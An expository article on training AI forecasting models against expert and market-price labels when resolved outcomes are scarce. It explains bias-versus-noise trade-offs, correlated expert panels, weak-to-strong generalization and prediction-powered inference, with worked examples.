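# Training forecasting models on expert agreement with sparse outcome checks

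## Why forecasting models run short of outcomes to learn from

Training on expert agreement is a way to teach a forecasting model before anyone knows the right answers. A forecasting model is a computer program, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, that takes a question about the future and returns a probability. The obvious way to improve one is to wait for the event, compare the forecast with what happened and adjust the model. When the wait is too long, developers can instead reward the model for coming close to the forecasts of human experts or to the price on a betting market, and use the few known outcomes to test it. The method belongs to judgmental forecasting, the branch in which forecasters weigh evidence about a particular event, such as an election or a war. The other branch projects a series of numbers, such as monthly sales, into the future.

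### From question to resolution

After Israel and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on June 24, 2025, traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, could bet on whether either side would break it by July 11. Under the rules quoted in Levy (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a drone, missile or air strike on the other country's soil or embassies counted as a break, but an intercepted missile, a cyberattack or an attack by an allied militia did not. A "yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents amounts to a forecast of 30%.

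Suppose a model makes a forecast on June 25. A trainer can compare it with that day's market price or ask a panel of experts. An *expert label* is a probability from experts, a crowd or a market that is used as the training target. A week later, the market price will reflect another week of news. The true answer comes last, and the moment it becomes known is the question's *resolution*. The *horizon* is the time from forecast to resolution, here sixteen days at most. The *outcome label* is the true answer, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A strike on June 30 would have resolved the question as yes that day, but it can't resolve as no until the deadline.

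Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, describe the same sequence of first price, later price and outcome, and suggest that the later price can sometimes serve as the label for the original forecast. The timing of the later price matters a good deal. When Levy collected prices in October 2025, the ceasefire market stood at 0.6%, and at that level an expert label is almost an outcome label.

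### Scores, calibration and two kinds of agreement

The usual measure of a forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% on the ceasefire question scores 0.09 if the answer is no and 0.49 if it is yes. Someone who forecasts 50% on every question scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that its expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they really believe. Levy's example of a fair die makes the point. The chance of a six is 1/6, and four possible forecasts fare as follows:

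| Forecast for a six | Score if a six comes up | Score if it does not | Average over many rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| 16.7% | 0.694 | 0.028 | 0.139 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.833 |

The correct forecast has the best average score, but on any single roll some wrong forecast scores better. Five times in six, the best-scoring forecast is 0%. Outcome labels therefore train a model toward the correct forecast only when there are many of them. The same is true under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily.

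*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance should happen. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without much skill, for example by giving each face of a fair die a probability of 1/6, or by forecasting a town's average chance of rain every day without looking at the sky. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that proper scores also reward sharpness, which means moving forecasts away from the average when the evidence warrants it. An evaluator can't measure calibration from one question, and has to group many resolved questions by forecast probability, say 65% to 70%, and count how many of the events happened.

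The word "agreement" has two senses here, and neither should be confused with any of the above. *Consensus* is agreement among the experts. If ten experts put the chance of a broken ceasefire between 28% and 32%, consensus is high. *Expert agreement* is how close the model's forecasts are to the expert labels, so a model that answers 70% has low expert agreement on that question even though consensus is high. A model can also have high expert agreement when consensus is low, if it matches the average of a badly split panel. An evaluator can measure both on June 25, without knowing what will happen.

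### How a label changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Levy used Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model answers the same question many times (sixteen in most of the runs) and the training procedure compares each reward with the group's average. For example, the model might give four answers to the ceasefire question: 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%. If the outcome is no and the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, the penalties are 0.01, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.81, with an average of 0.29. Training then makes the first three answers more likely, especially 10%, and the 90% answer less likely. If a market price of 30% replaces the outcome, the penalties become 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.36, and training favors 30% most. Replacing the outcome with a price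 is easy because only the label changes.

### Four kinds of scarcity

The most obvious cause of the shortage is long horizons. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces an ongoing test of AI forecasters that includes questions at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years. Models were first tested in the summer of 2024, so their ten-year forecasts can't be scored until 2034. By then the outcomes will be of little use for improving those models.

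Rare events are a separate problem because a model may learn almost nothing from a single outcome, even one that arrives quickly. Lee and colleagues give the example of American presidential elections, which happen once every four years and differ so much that lessons from one carry over poorly to the next. Very unlikely events are even harder to learn from. If a hundred unrelated questions each have a true 1% chance of ending in yes, there is a better than one-in-three chance that they all end in no. In that case, a forecaster who said 0% every time gets a better Brier score than one who gave the correct 1%, although the difference between 0% and 1% may be exactly what a government or an insurer wants to know.

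Some questions never resolve. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks how a Democratic win at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, there is nothing to score, and a prediction market has to refund the bets. If they win, observers never learn what would have happened if they had lost. Even a long record of such cases would not isolate cause and effect, since a bad economy might itself have produced the win. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, is trying to address this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Questions with no agreed test pose a similar problem. Lee and colleagues give the example of whether ChatGPT has been good for the teaching of English.

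The fourth kind of scarcity arises because a language model has already read about most of the millions of resolved questions in history. Its training text stops at a *knowledge cutoff*, and it can recall the answers to questions resolved before then. Rewarding it for recall trains memory, when the aim is to train search and reasoning. Xu and colleagues distinguish this leak from a second one, in which the evidence given to the model includes documents written after the forecast date. Developers can prevent the second leak with some work. Levy, for example, let models read Wikipedia articles only as they stood before the forecast date. To avoid the first leak, developers are limited to questions resolved between the cutoff and the present. Lee and colleagues point out that this period is longer for an older model, but that an older model is a weaker forecaster. They add that a short period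 may be unrepresentative. A model that learned about economic indicators during a boom may do badly in a slump. Developers can also have AI systems write and resolve many new questions from the daily news, but only at short horizons.

### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The shortage of outcomes has not stopped AI systems from catching up with very good human forecasters on questions that resolve soon. In the first ForecastBench results, Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters, people with consistently strong records in forecasting tournaments, clearly beat the best language model. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system also ranked above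 the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions are often about one-off events, so they test judgment more than the benchmark's other half, which the organizers generate from public data series.

The comparison is weakened by the age of its human data. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer models. It acknowledges this limitation, which Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* strongly emphasizes. Entrants also receive the current market price with each market question, and a reanalysis by Dominus (2026) found that, as of August 11, 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than that price. None had beaten it by more than luck could explain, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

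Contests with current human entrants show similar results. On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, for the first time. Other AI systems took second and fifth place, the Hindustan Times reported, though the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, also pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Individual professionals still held the top four places in the summer ranking. Together, these results seem to support a claim of parity with human forecasters, but not of superiority.

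None of these results tests forecasts made many years ahead. The cup has a horizon of four months, and a system can enter the main ForecastBench ranking 50 days after submission. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgment is still better over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously. Conditional questions also seem harder. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tried them about a year ago. So the shortage of outcomes now matters most for distant, rare and conditional questions, where nobody can say how good the models are.

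### Expert forecasts as a substitute

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) divides forecasting by horizon. For tomorrow's news, AI systems can generate and resolve enough questions for a model to learn rules of thumb that nobody could put into words. From one to twelve months, there are fewer answers, but enough to find out which kinds of reasoning tend to do well. It argues that beyond a year there is no ground truth to train on, so trainers will have to rely on human feedback from people such as superforecasters or policy analysts. The medium range then becomes a "lab" for working out what feedback to give. Human feedback is broader than expert labels, since it can include a verdict on an argument as well as a probability to match.

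Lee and colleagues recommend using market prices as labels where few similar events exist, and later prices where a question has no outcome yet. They also warn that a model trained on prices alone will struggle to surpass the market, and they would keep outcomes in the reward wherever they are available. Levy trained on the prices of Polymarket's 512 busiest markets with no outcome labels, largely because single outcomes are such a noisy training signal. Karger and colleagues had already made a similar substitution in testing. Until a market question resolves, their benchmark, ForecastBench, scores a forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast.

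Markets cannot supply labels for every kind of question that lacks outcomes. Alexander observes that traders dislike tying up money for decades, and few markets take conditional bets. Most long-range and conditional questions would therefore need labels from a recruited, paid panel of experts, whose own record on such questions may be thin. The outcomes that do arrive are still useful for checking these substitutes, which are only as trustworthy as the checks that go with them. An *outcome check* compares forecasts with a limited set of resolved questions in order to correct a model, choose between models or stop training.

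## What an expert forecast is worth as a training label

An outcome label is always correct about what happened, but a single one gives little information about how likely that outcome was. An expert's forecast is usually closer to the probability the model should learn, though it can be wrong in the same direction across many questions. The more useful label for training depends on the size of that shared error and on how many similar questions the trainer has.

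### Noise against bias

Take a question with a true probability *q*, meaning that a share *q* of cases with the same evidence would end in yes. A forecast *p* misses the outcome partly because the forecaster has misjudged *q* and partly because chance turns every probability into a 0 or a 1. The effect of chance averages zero and is unrelated to the forecaster's mistake, so squaring and averaging leaves two separate terms. The expected Brier score is

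(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

If the true chance *q* is 30%, chance contributes *q*(1 − *q*) = 0.21 to every forecaster's expected score. An expert who answers 35% has an expected score of 0.2125, only 0.0025 worse than one who answers 30%.

We can write the expert label as *m* = *q* + *b* + *e*, where *b* is the *shared error*, which all the experts make in the same direction on questions of this kind, and *e* is one expert's own noise, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If a trainer estimates *q* by averaging outcome labels from *N* similar cases, the expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*)/*N*, which shrinks toward zero as *N* grows. With expert labels, it is *b*² + σ²/*N*, which never falls below *b*².

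For a true chance of 30%, a shared error of 5 percentage points and individual noise of 10 points, the typical errors (the square roots of these quantities) are as follows:

| Similar cases | Error with outcome labels | Error with expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 points | 11.2 points |
| 10 | 14.5 points | 5.9 points |
| 80 | 5.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 5.0 points |

The break-even number of cases is (*q*(1 − *q*) − σ²)/*b*², which is 80 here. It is very sensitive to the shared error, *b*. Outcomes become the better labels after 20 cases if the experts are all off by 10 points, and after 2,000 if they are off by one point.

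Experts need to be more precise when events are rare. When the true chance is 1%, outcomes vary so little that expert forecasts that scatter by ten percentage points are no better than outcomes as labels, even for a single case. Forecasts that scatter by one point and average half a point too high are better than outcomes until the trainer has about 390 cases, among which the trainer would expect about four events.

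No two real questions have exactly the same *q*, so a trainer can't look up *N*. A model pools questions that share features, and an expert error biases the model only if it persists across the pooled questions. If experts overrate the chance of a ceasefire in one region and underrate it equally in another, the errors cancel in a model that ignores region, but a model that takes region into account learns both.

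The same trade-off appears in *distillation*, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities instead of from the correct answers alone. *A statistical perspective on distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) shows that a teacher with the true probabilities reduces the variance of the student's training objective. If the teacher's probabilities are only approximate, the trainer has to weigh that benefit against the teacher's bias. Menon and colleagues also point out that an accurate teacher is not enough, because its probabilities have to be good too. An expert who says 5% whenever the true probability is 30%, and 95% whenever it is 70%, still picks the likelier side each time but gives labels that are 25 percentage points off.

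### How many experts a panel is worth

Adding experts reduces *e* and leaves *b* alone. Suppose that each expert's total error has the same variance and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging *n* of them multiplies the variance by (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, whereas averaging *k* independent experts would multiply it by 1/*k*. Setting the two equal shows that the panel is worth

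*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. However large the panel, this number stays below 1/ρ. The result comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts are worth | 30 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
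| 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The earlier example belongs in the row for a correlation of 0.2. If the shared error varies from question to question with a typical size of 5 points, and individual noise is 10 points, the correlation is 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.1²) = 0.2. At that correlation, a panel of ten gets most of the available benefit. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, describe the value of one more correlated expert as "usually very little".

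Correlations between real experts can be much higher than 0.2. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites ranges of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. When thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Using figures like these in the formula requires care, because it needs the correlation between errors, and two excellent forecasters will give similar answers because both are close to the truth. If the errors at *Time* were as strongly correlated as the forecasts, the thirteen people were equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters.

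Much of the correlation between experts' forecasts comes from the evidence they share. Broomell and Budescu model each expert's opinion as a weighted average of the available indicators plus random error, and find that the correlation among the indicators has the largest effect on how closely experts agree. Suppose two experts use the same five indicators, each pair of which has a correlation of 0.5. One expert gives them weights of 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and the other uses equally uneven weights in an unrelated order. By Broomell and Budescu's formula, the two sets of forecasts have a correlation of 0.94 before any random error. A trainer will therefore gain little independence by recruiting experts who hold different theories but read the same newspapers.

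An expert can therefore improve a panel by differing from its other members as well as by being accurate. Broomell and Budescu describe a 1978 result by Hogarth that adding experts who lower the panel's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate individuals. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found a similar effect among language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. The six most accurate models duplicated one another, so replacing some of them with models ranked 15th to 32nd improved both a panel's accuracy and its effective size, meaning the number of independent votes it was worth. All 32 models together had an effective size of about two.

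Language models are cheap enough to stand in for a panel of experts, so the correlation between their errors matters to anyone who wants expert labels in bulk. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven developers. At that correlation, the nine models are worth 2.18 independent votes, and a panel of similar models can't exceed about 2.6 however many are added. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality.

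Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured something very close to the split between *b* and *e*. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized models about quantities that can only be estimated, and separated each model's average error on a question from the scatter of its individual answers. The average error typically accounted for 91% of the variance. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model reduced error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if individual answers had missed by just as much but each had been equally likely to be too high or too low. Using a median or a trimmed mean instead of the mean does not remove the shared error, because if every answer is too high by some amount, so is any such summary of them.

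Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models see one another's answers and revise their own. Three rounds of this reduced the spread within teams by 93% but left the shared component essentially unchanged, so the models agreed much more with almost no gain in accuracy.

### Beating every expert and keeping their shared error

If the penalty is the squared distance from the expert label, the best answer a model can learn is the average label, *q* + *b*, because the experts' individual noise cancels over many questions. In the running example, each expert is typically 11 points from the truth and the trained model is 5 points away, so the model outperforms every member of the panel without having seen an outcome.

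More training, more experts or more questions of the same kind won't reduce the remaining 5 points of error. Expert agreement can't reveal it either, because experts who are 5 points too high when the true probability is 30% produce the same labels as unbiased experts when it is 35%. Training on market prices alone, as Levy did, therefore teaches a model the market's forecast, including any error the traders share.

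How a model imitates its experts also matters. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on chess games from an online server, leaving out players above a chosen rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, but only when they almost always played the move they assigned the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that reproduces the experts' mixture of moves can't beat the best expert, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. Choosing the most common move works like a majority vote, which removes blunders that different players make in different positions. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its training games.

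Forecasts are numbers, and the Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome (lower is better), so averaging alone can beat the best expert. If the true chance is 30%, forecasts of 20% and 40% each add 0.01 to the expected score, while their average adds nothing. But a language model that answers 20% half the time and 40% the other half still adds 0.01. To get the benefit of averaging, a trainer has to reward closeness to the average forecast or average the model's own answers.

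Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the condition that errors be independent. They trained a small language model on texts by simulated experts about fictional people and places. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because the experts' true answers matched and their false ones differed at random. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions, which a majority vote would preserve.

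They also describe how a model can do better than its sources even then. If people write more about the subjects they know, the training data contains more good answers than bad ones on each subject. Prediction markets may have some of this advantage, since traders choose which questions to bet on. A panel whose members must answer every question loses that advantage unless the trainer gives more weight to specialists.

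### Theorems on students that outdo their teachers

A model can also surpass a single flawed teacher. Burns and colleagues showed this in 2023 by training GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2. The student outperformed its teacher, though it did not match a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Researchers call the effect *weak-to-strong generalization*, and Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved an inequality that helps to explain it:

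student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

The errors are average squared distances from the truth, and the *misfit* is the average squared distance between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's labels. If the teacher's error is 0.0125 and the misfit is 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.0025.

The proof is geometric. Each possible way of assigning forecasts to questions is a point in space, and the ones the student can produce form a region. Training moves the student to the point in that region closest to the teacher. If the region is convex (it has no dents) and contains the truth, the lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth meet at a right angle or a wider one. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

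The picture assumes that the student can represent the truth exactly, that the region is convex (a blend of any two forecasting rules available to the student is also available), and that training finds the closest point, which takes unlimited labels. Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version, with extra error terms, for limited data and a student that can only approximate the truth. Their experiments on the properties of molecules show why these terms are needed. For the best of eight teachers on one data set, the teacher's error minus the misfit was 0.90, but the student's error was 1.07.

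The theorem allows the student to copy an error that the experts share. Suppose that experts overstate the chance of war by 5 points. A capable language model can easily represent the rule "add five points to questions about war", so the point in the region closest to the teacher is the teacher itself. The misfit is then zero, and the inequality guarantees only that the student will be no worse than the teacher. In the simplest case, where the region is a flat surface, the teacher's error divides exactly into a part that the student can represent, which it keeps in full, and a part that it can't, which it discards. Individual noise mostly falls into the discarded part because nothing in the question predicts it. A bias that follows the subject of the question is predictable, and a stronger student may be better at picking it up.

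The theorem also makes expert agreement an awkward measure of progress, because the student's guaranteed improvement over the teacher equals its remaining disagreement with the teacher. But disagreement alone doesn't show that the student has improved. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model teach the worse one, the disagreement matched the student's loss of accuracy. A trainer can't tell these two cases apart without outcomes.

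Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to a family of penalties that includes cross-entropy, the penalty behind the logarithmic score. It also replaces the convex region with blends of several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) identifies an ideal case in which the leftover error term disappears because the student's predictions match the average of the teachers that might have produced that student. A trainer usually can't compute this average.

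In other theorems, the student's advantage comes from limits on its training. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyze a simple image-recognition network that teaches a more complex one. When data is plentiful, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training, but they observed that further training can undo some of the gain. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student of exactly the same kind as its teacher. The student does better than its teacher only when the number of teacher-labeled examples is within a certain range, because it misses the signal with too few and inherits the teacher's noise with too many.

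That last finding differs from the calculation for a panel, where more labels always help because the noise is independent from one question to the next. A trained teacher model's noise was fixed during training, so all its labels share the same errors. A developer who replaces human experts with a single AI forecaster should therefore expect extra labels to stop helping, and possibly to do harm.

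The possible gains are large in some of these models. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, describe conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. They also find conditions with no improvement. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that a student can filter out a teacher's random variation but can improve only up to a limit when the teacher lacks part of the structure needed to represent the truth. None of these theorems deals with forecasting questions, and all apply only if the teacher's mistakes are of a kind the student doesn't learn.

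### Prices, later prices and outcomes

Lee and colleagues apply the trade between noise and bias to the choice between a starting price, a later price and the outcome. They imagine a rocket launch with a preliminary test. Let π be the chance that the test goes well, β the chance of a successful launch after a good test and α the chance after a bad one. At the start, the probability that the model should learn is

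(1 − π)α + πβ.

The starting price depends on the traders' estimates of all three numbers. The later price is set after the test result is known, so any misjudgment of π no longer affects it. The outcome contains no human judgment. Each step removes a source of bias but adds noise, because chance has decided more of the result.

Suppose, for example, that the test has a 60% chance of going well, and that the launch succeeds 80% of the time after a good test and 20% after a bad one. The true probability of success before the test is then 56%. Traders put the test's chances at 70% and overestimate the launch's chances after either result by two percentage points, so the starting price is 64%. The later price, after the test, is either 82% or 22%, and averages 58% over many launches. If the prices have no other noise, the starting price is the best label for up to 14 similar events, the later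 price for 15 to about 400, and the outcome for more than that.

Lee and colleagues ran simulations of this kind with two types of error in the traders' estimates, a shared bias and random variation due to who took part. Starting prices gave the best estimates when there were few similar events, but outcomes gave better ones as the number grew. The larger the traders' bias, the fewer events this took. Later prices were better than both in some conditions, especially when traders were unsure how the intermediate step would turn out and there was a moderate number of events. The researchers chose the noise levels for illustration, so the simulations support the direction of their advice to use market prices when similar events are few, but don't show how many real elections or wars it takes before outcomes become the better labels.

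A training label can also combine a market forecast with the outcome. Lee and colleagues describe a scheme by Halawi and colleagues that accepts any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price is 60% and the event happens, anything from 60% to 75% counts as correct. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) uses training targets that blend the final result of a company takeover with the market's estimate from seven days after the forecast. The market's weight is 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls to zero as the deal nears resolution.

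Blending outcome and expert labels can work better than using either kind alone, because the luck in the outcomes is unrelated to the experts' mistakes. With 80 similar cases in the running example, an equal mix halves the expected squared error, which reduces the typical error from 5.1 points to 3.6. The fewer the cases, the more weight the expert labels should get. The right weight also depends on the size of *b*, which a trainer can't estimate without some outcomes.

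## How a small number of outcomes can correct a model trained on experts

A developer who has expert labels for ten thousand questions may see only a few hundred of them resolve before the model has to be ready. The developer can use those outcomes in five main ways: to help set the reward, to adjust a finished model's forecasts, to choose between models, to decide when to stop training, or to run a final audit on outcomes held back until then. An outcome used in any of the first four ways no longer provides an independent test of the resulting model.

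### Outcomes as part of the reward

The simplest mixed reward adds two penalties. For a question with forecast *p*, outcome *y* and expert label *m*, the model minimizes

(1 − λ)(*p* − *y*)² + λ(*p* − *m*)²,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the experts. Setting the derivative to zero gives *p* = (1 − λ)*y* + λ*m*. Over many similar questions the outcomes average *q*, the true probability, so the model learns

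(1 − λ)*q* + λ*m*.

Suppose the true chance is *q* and the experts' labels average *q* + *b*, where *b* is their shared error. The model then learns *q* + λ*b*, where λ is the weight on the experts' labels, so it keeps some of the shared error whenever λ is above zero. For example, if the true chance is 30%, the experts say 35%, and labels and outcomes have equal weight, the model learns 32.5%.

The problem is worse when outcomes are scarce, because expert labels far outnumber them. Suppose experts assign a 35% probability to each of 1,000 similar questions, and 30 of the 100 that have resolved came out yes. If the developer trains on those 100 outcomes and on expert labels for the other 900 questions, the model learns 34.5%. To lower that to 32.5%, halfway between the experts' forecast and the outcome rate, the developer has to weight each outcome nine times as heavily as an expert label.

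Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive the best weight for a general version of this problem, in which a few true labels correct many cheap ones. In the running example, with *n* resolved questions and enough expert labels to average out individual noise, their formula puts the weight on outcomes at *b*²/(*b*² + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*):

| Resolved questions | Best weight on outcomes | Bias that remains | Typical error of the blend | Typical error with outcomes alone |
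|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 4.5 points | 4.7 points | 14.5 points |
| 80 | 49% | 2.6 points | 3.6 points | 5.1 points |
| 500 | 86% | 0.7 points | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |

With ten outcomes, the best available blend keeps nine-tenths of the experts' bias. Frankel and colleagues' method estimates the size of that bias from the data during training. In their experiments, the method relied almost entirely on the easily collected labels when those were accurate, and settled on a mixture when they were biased. The tasks were human preferences between answers and school mathematics, so the results are not evidence about forecasting.

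Lee and colleagues suggest another way to combine the two signals, which is to keep the reward for outcomes and add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the model's forecast and the market price. If the outcome reward is the logarithmic score and the developer measures the divergence from the price, the model again learns a weighted average, (*q* + λ*m*)/(1 + λ), where λ can now be any positive number. If the outcome reward is the Brier score instead, the penalty's pull toward the price, per point of disagreement, is about 13 times as strong at 2% as at 50%, so the model would come close to copying the market on rare events. Lee and colleagues would reduce the penalty for markets with few participants. They also mention giving the model the price as an input, which lets it learn from outcomes when to depart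 from the market.

Lee and colleagues argue that a later market price comes closest to replacing an outcome when it has moved far from its starting point, is near 0% or 100%, and comes from a well-calibrated market. If there is no market, the model's own forecast may work instead, but only if it is made later, when it can reflect news that the model lacked at the start.

Collecting only extreme prices can introduce its own bias. In the ceasefire market, a strike would have sent the price to nearly 100% within hours, while each quiet day lowered it only a little. A developer who gathered extreme prices from many such markets halfway to their deadlines would therefore collect too many near 100% relative to those near 0%.

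### Prediction-powered inference

A different approach uses outcomes to measure the experts' error and then subtracts it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements, building on older methods from survey sampling. For an average, the estimate is

(mean expert label over all questions) + (mean of *y* − *m* over the resolved questions).

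Suppose the experts' labels average 52% over 10,000 questions. Among the 100 that have resolved, the experts averaged 51% but only 47% of the events happened. The experts were 4 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate for the whole pool is 48%.

The squared standard error is roughly Var(*m*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *m*)/*n*, where *m* is the expert label, *y* is the outcome, *N* is the total number of questions, and *n* is the number that have resolved. When *N* is large, the first term is tiny, so the method helps when the gap between outcome and expert label varies less than the outcome itself.

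In one example pool, half the questions have a true chance of 10%, half have 90%, and the experts give the true chance for every question. Outcomes alone have a variance of 0.25, because half the events happen overall. The gap between outcome and forecast has a variance of only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, since the experts already know which events are likely. The ratio is 0.25 / 0.09 ≈ 2.78, so 100 outcomes used with the forecasts give the same precision as about 278 outcomes alone. If the experts were 5 points too high throughout, the correction would remove the bias and the gain would be the same.

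| True chances in the two halves of the pool | 100 outcomes do the work of |
|---|---|
| 5% and 95% | 526 |
| 10% and 90% | 278 |
| 20% and 80% | 156 |
| 30% and 70% | 119 |
| 40% and 60% | 104 |
| 50% and 50% | 100 |

The gain disappears near 50% because even perfect experts can't predict which of two equally likely outcomes will happen, so no forecast can remove that variation. Imperfect experts can even make the estimate less precise. If every true chance is 50% and the experts' labels scatter by ten points, the correction adds their noise, and 100 outcomes give an estimate only as precise as 96 would without the labels.

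*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixed this weakness by giving the expert labels an adjustable weight. When estimating an average, the weight depends on how closely the labels and outcomes vary together. If the labels are useless, the weight falls to zero, leaving the ordinary average of the outcomes. In the paper's simulations, the adjusted method was essentially never worse than either using the predictions in full or ignoring them. The theory assumes large samples. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes versions for other settings, including one for small samples that computes confidence intervals by resampling the data, and one that sets a separate weight for each group of questions.

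The same correction works as a training objective. The developer penalizes the model's distance from the expert labels on all questions. On the resolved questions, the developer also adds the penalty for distance from the outcome and subtracts the penalty for distance from the expert label. In expectation, *b* cancels and the model learns *q*. *Training with ML-labeled Data via Stochastic First- and Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) adjusts the weight on the cheap labels at every training step. Its guarantee requires the source of those labels to be independent of the sampled questions, so it would not hold if the experts had already seen some of the outcomes.

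Removing the bias adds noise. Frankel and colleagues prove that, except in a special case of perfect correlation, an unbiased correction has a minimum variance proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of outcomes, however many expert labels the developer adds. If every question has a true chance of 30%, that minimum equals the variance from using the outcomes alone. A developer with only ten outcomes would do better to accept the biased blend, but there is little reason to accept it with 500.

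### When the experts are grading an equal

Estimating how often events happen is easier than estimating how good a model is. Suppose the model, like the experts, gives exactly the right probability for every question in the earlier pool of 10% and 90% questions. Its expected Brier score is then 0.09 on each question, so the expert labels can't help predict which forecasts will score 0.01 and which 0.81. Adding the labels to 100 outcomes therefore makes the estimate of the model's score no more precise. If the model instead swapped the two probabilities on a tenth of the questions, the labels would help identify its mistakes, and 100 outcomes with labels would give as precise an estimate as 164 without them.

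*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. In the paper's experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that once a cheap judge has graded a very large test set, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small set of true labels used to calibrate the judge.

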